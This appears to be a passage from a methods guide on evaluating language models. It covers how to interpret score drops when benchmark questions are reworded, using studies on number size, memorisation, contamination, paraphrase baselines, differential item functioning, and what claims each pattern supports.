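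*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was higher than the average score on the variants. The researchers interpreted the drop as a sign that models lack genuine reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) tested 20 of those models again with a mixed-effects regression that gave each template its own difficulty. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, as measured by number load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a question. For example, a question might ask how many minutes a pump that removes 15 litres a minute takes to empty a 240-litre tank. Its load is 2.38 + 1.18 = 3.56. With 2,400 litres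 and 150 litres a minute, the answer is still 16, but the load is 5.56.

After Długosz and colleagues controlled for this load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The causes also seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it had trouble with large numbers. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral dropped only with the original prompt format and were largely unaffected by number size, so the researchers attribute their drops to patterns learned in training.

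This is a good reason to doubt the original interpretation, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop. The comparison includes only 100 original questions, so it could easily miss a loss of a few points. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every newer model it tested also did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but the GSM-Symbolic questions had the same larger numbers.

To separate memorisation from the effect of a style, a tester can put both public and fresh items into both wordings. These results are invented:

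| | Original style | Dialect | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Fresh items | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The dialect lowers the score by two points when the model can't have seen either wording. The other four points of the drop on the public items probably come from losing familiar text. The two sets should be similar in difficulty because the drops are in points, not logits, but they don't have to match exactly because each drop compares versions of the same items.

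Supposedly new test questions also need to be checked for overlap with older material. *MathArena* (2025) compares models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the years. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 exam than this adjustment predicts, which suggests that they had trained on it. But *MathArena* also found that eight of the 2025 problems were similar to problems already online.

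Researchers without fresh items sometimes use paraphrases to detect memorisation. In *MathConstruct* (2025), models scored nearly the same on original and reworded problems, and the paper concludes that there was little contamination. This is sound, because a model that depended on familiar wording should have lost points. Inferring contamination from a drop in scores is much less reliable. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions, partly by referring to things indirectly. Six models lost an average of 7.0 points on the indirect versions, and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper links the drops in those two subjects to their high contamination. But indirect wording also adds the step of working out what is meant, and law questions depend heavily on exact terms. The 100 questions also covered six subjects, so a drop of 19.8 points is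 only about three questions per model.

*Same Question, Different Answers* points out that models often fail an original question and then succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation of the original can't explain. Memorisation could still cause a net drop in score, because a model can gain on some items by chance and lose more on others without the familiar wording.

### Adding a plain paraphrase for comparison

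Drops in score, like flips, need to be compared with a baseline of plain paraphrases by the same rewriter. If a model loses three points on plain paraphrases and seven on dialect versions, only four of the seven points are specific to the dialect.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) shows how much this comparison can change a conclusion. The researchers gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. The answers place a model on an economic scale, where higher scores are further right. The researchers then replaced the official translations with new ones made from the English text. Separately, they reworded the questionnaire within each language by translating it into German and back. The table shows differences in economic score from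 English.

| Comparison | Official wording | New translation | Reworded in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |

GPT-3.5's shift in French persisted under every wording, though its size varied. Its shift in Spanish disappeared when both languages were reworded. Qwen-2.5 had no shift in Spanish with the official wording but a clear one after rewording.

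The new translations may agree with the official ones partly because both use the same English baseline. Rewording the English statements moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, so a new leftward shift attributed to Spanish could come largely from a change in the English scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues rightly do not claim to have measured a pure effect of language. They collected the versions in separate sessions, so some of the differences might also come from changes in the models.

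The questionnaire has no correct answers, so difficulty is not an issue in this study. In an accuracy test, the four points specific to the dialect could still mean that the dialect versions are harder, and the tester would need results from human test-takers to find out.

### Why DIF is evidence and not a verdict

Whether an item with DIF is biased depends on what caused the DIF. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for causes in 42,180 items from US state tests of English and mathematics. They trained a language model to predict an item's DIF from its text for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys. They then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair.

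Many of the influential words were ordinary vocabulary for the subject, such as "summarize" and "equation". Words that favoured girls often came from writing items. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score. Writing is part of what the test is meant to measure, so removing those items would make the test worse. The researchers add that writing items may be flagged only because they are a minority. If most items tested writing, the others might be flagged instead.

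The same can happen with reworded benchmarks. For example, the synonym versions of law questions might become harder relative to other subjects. If the rewriter replaced legal terms the questions were meant to test, the DIF comes from a change in content and the items need repair. If it replaced only everyday words, the DIF is better evidence that the models handle the new wording badly. A reviewer can tell which happened by reading the items, but should also read a random sample of unflagged ones, because the same replacements may be just as common there. Maeda and Lu warn that the links they found are correlations, so removing a word linked to DIF may leave the DIF unchanged.

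### Is coping with wording part of the ability?

Some researchers would reject the attempt to separate ability from wording. *Position* (2025) argues that an evaluation should rest on a stated theory of capability. It considers a true score unknowable and treats rewording as a test of whether conclusions are stable. If a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model solves arithmetic problems as people pose them, understanding those people is part of the ability being measured. A model that fails on dialect versions then has less of that ability, and calling the drop bias would be a mistake.

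Studdiford and Lupyan argue, more radically, that both people and models reason largely by matching patterns in the whole content of a problem. If so, there may be no skill fully independent of wording for a benchmark to isolate. They also acknowledge that a system might have an abstract skill but show it only in some conditions.

For a chat assistant, the broader definition of ability is better, because users will not rewrite their questions in textbook prose. But the tester still has to report each style separately. A model that scores 85% on standard text and 75% on a dialect that makes up a tenth of requests averages 84%, which hides how much worse the model serves speakers of the dialect. The broader definition also covers only wordings that people use and understand, so a broken item or a contrived passive sentence is still an unfair test.

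The narrower definition suits a benchmark that claims to measure only arithmetic, since readers would otherwise take a low score to mean that the model can't calculate.

### From pattern to permitted claim

The rows below follow the order in which a tester should check the explanations. More than one row can apply to the same drop.

| Pattern | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|
| The change is no larger than between repeated runs of the original | There is no evidence that the wording matters; only a narrow confidence interval supports saying that it doesn't |
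| The drop disappears after the tester repairs the grader or separates refusals | The version affects the form of the replies or the refusal rate, not the accuracy of the answers given |
| The drop disappears without the items that reviewers found faulty | The rewriting was faulty; the drop is not evidence about the models |
| The model drops on public items but not on fresh ones | Familiarity probably raised the original score, and the lower score is the better estimate |
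| Plain paraphrases cost as much as the style version | The model is sensitive to rewording in general; there is no evidence of a problem with this style |
| A few items move relative to the rest | These items need review; the DIF alone does not show bias |
| One model loses more logits than others on the same sound items | This model is more sensitive to the version than the others; the cause is still open |
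| All models lose about the same number of logits, and no people have taken the test | Scores are lower on this version; the tester can't say whether it is harder or the models share a weakness |
| All models lose about as much as people who use the style | The version is harder, and models should be compared only within the same version |
| Models lose clearly more than those people, on sound and fresh items with neutral grading | The models handle this style badly; this is bias if the style is irrelevant to the benchmark's stated purpose, and lower ability if it is part of that purpose |
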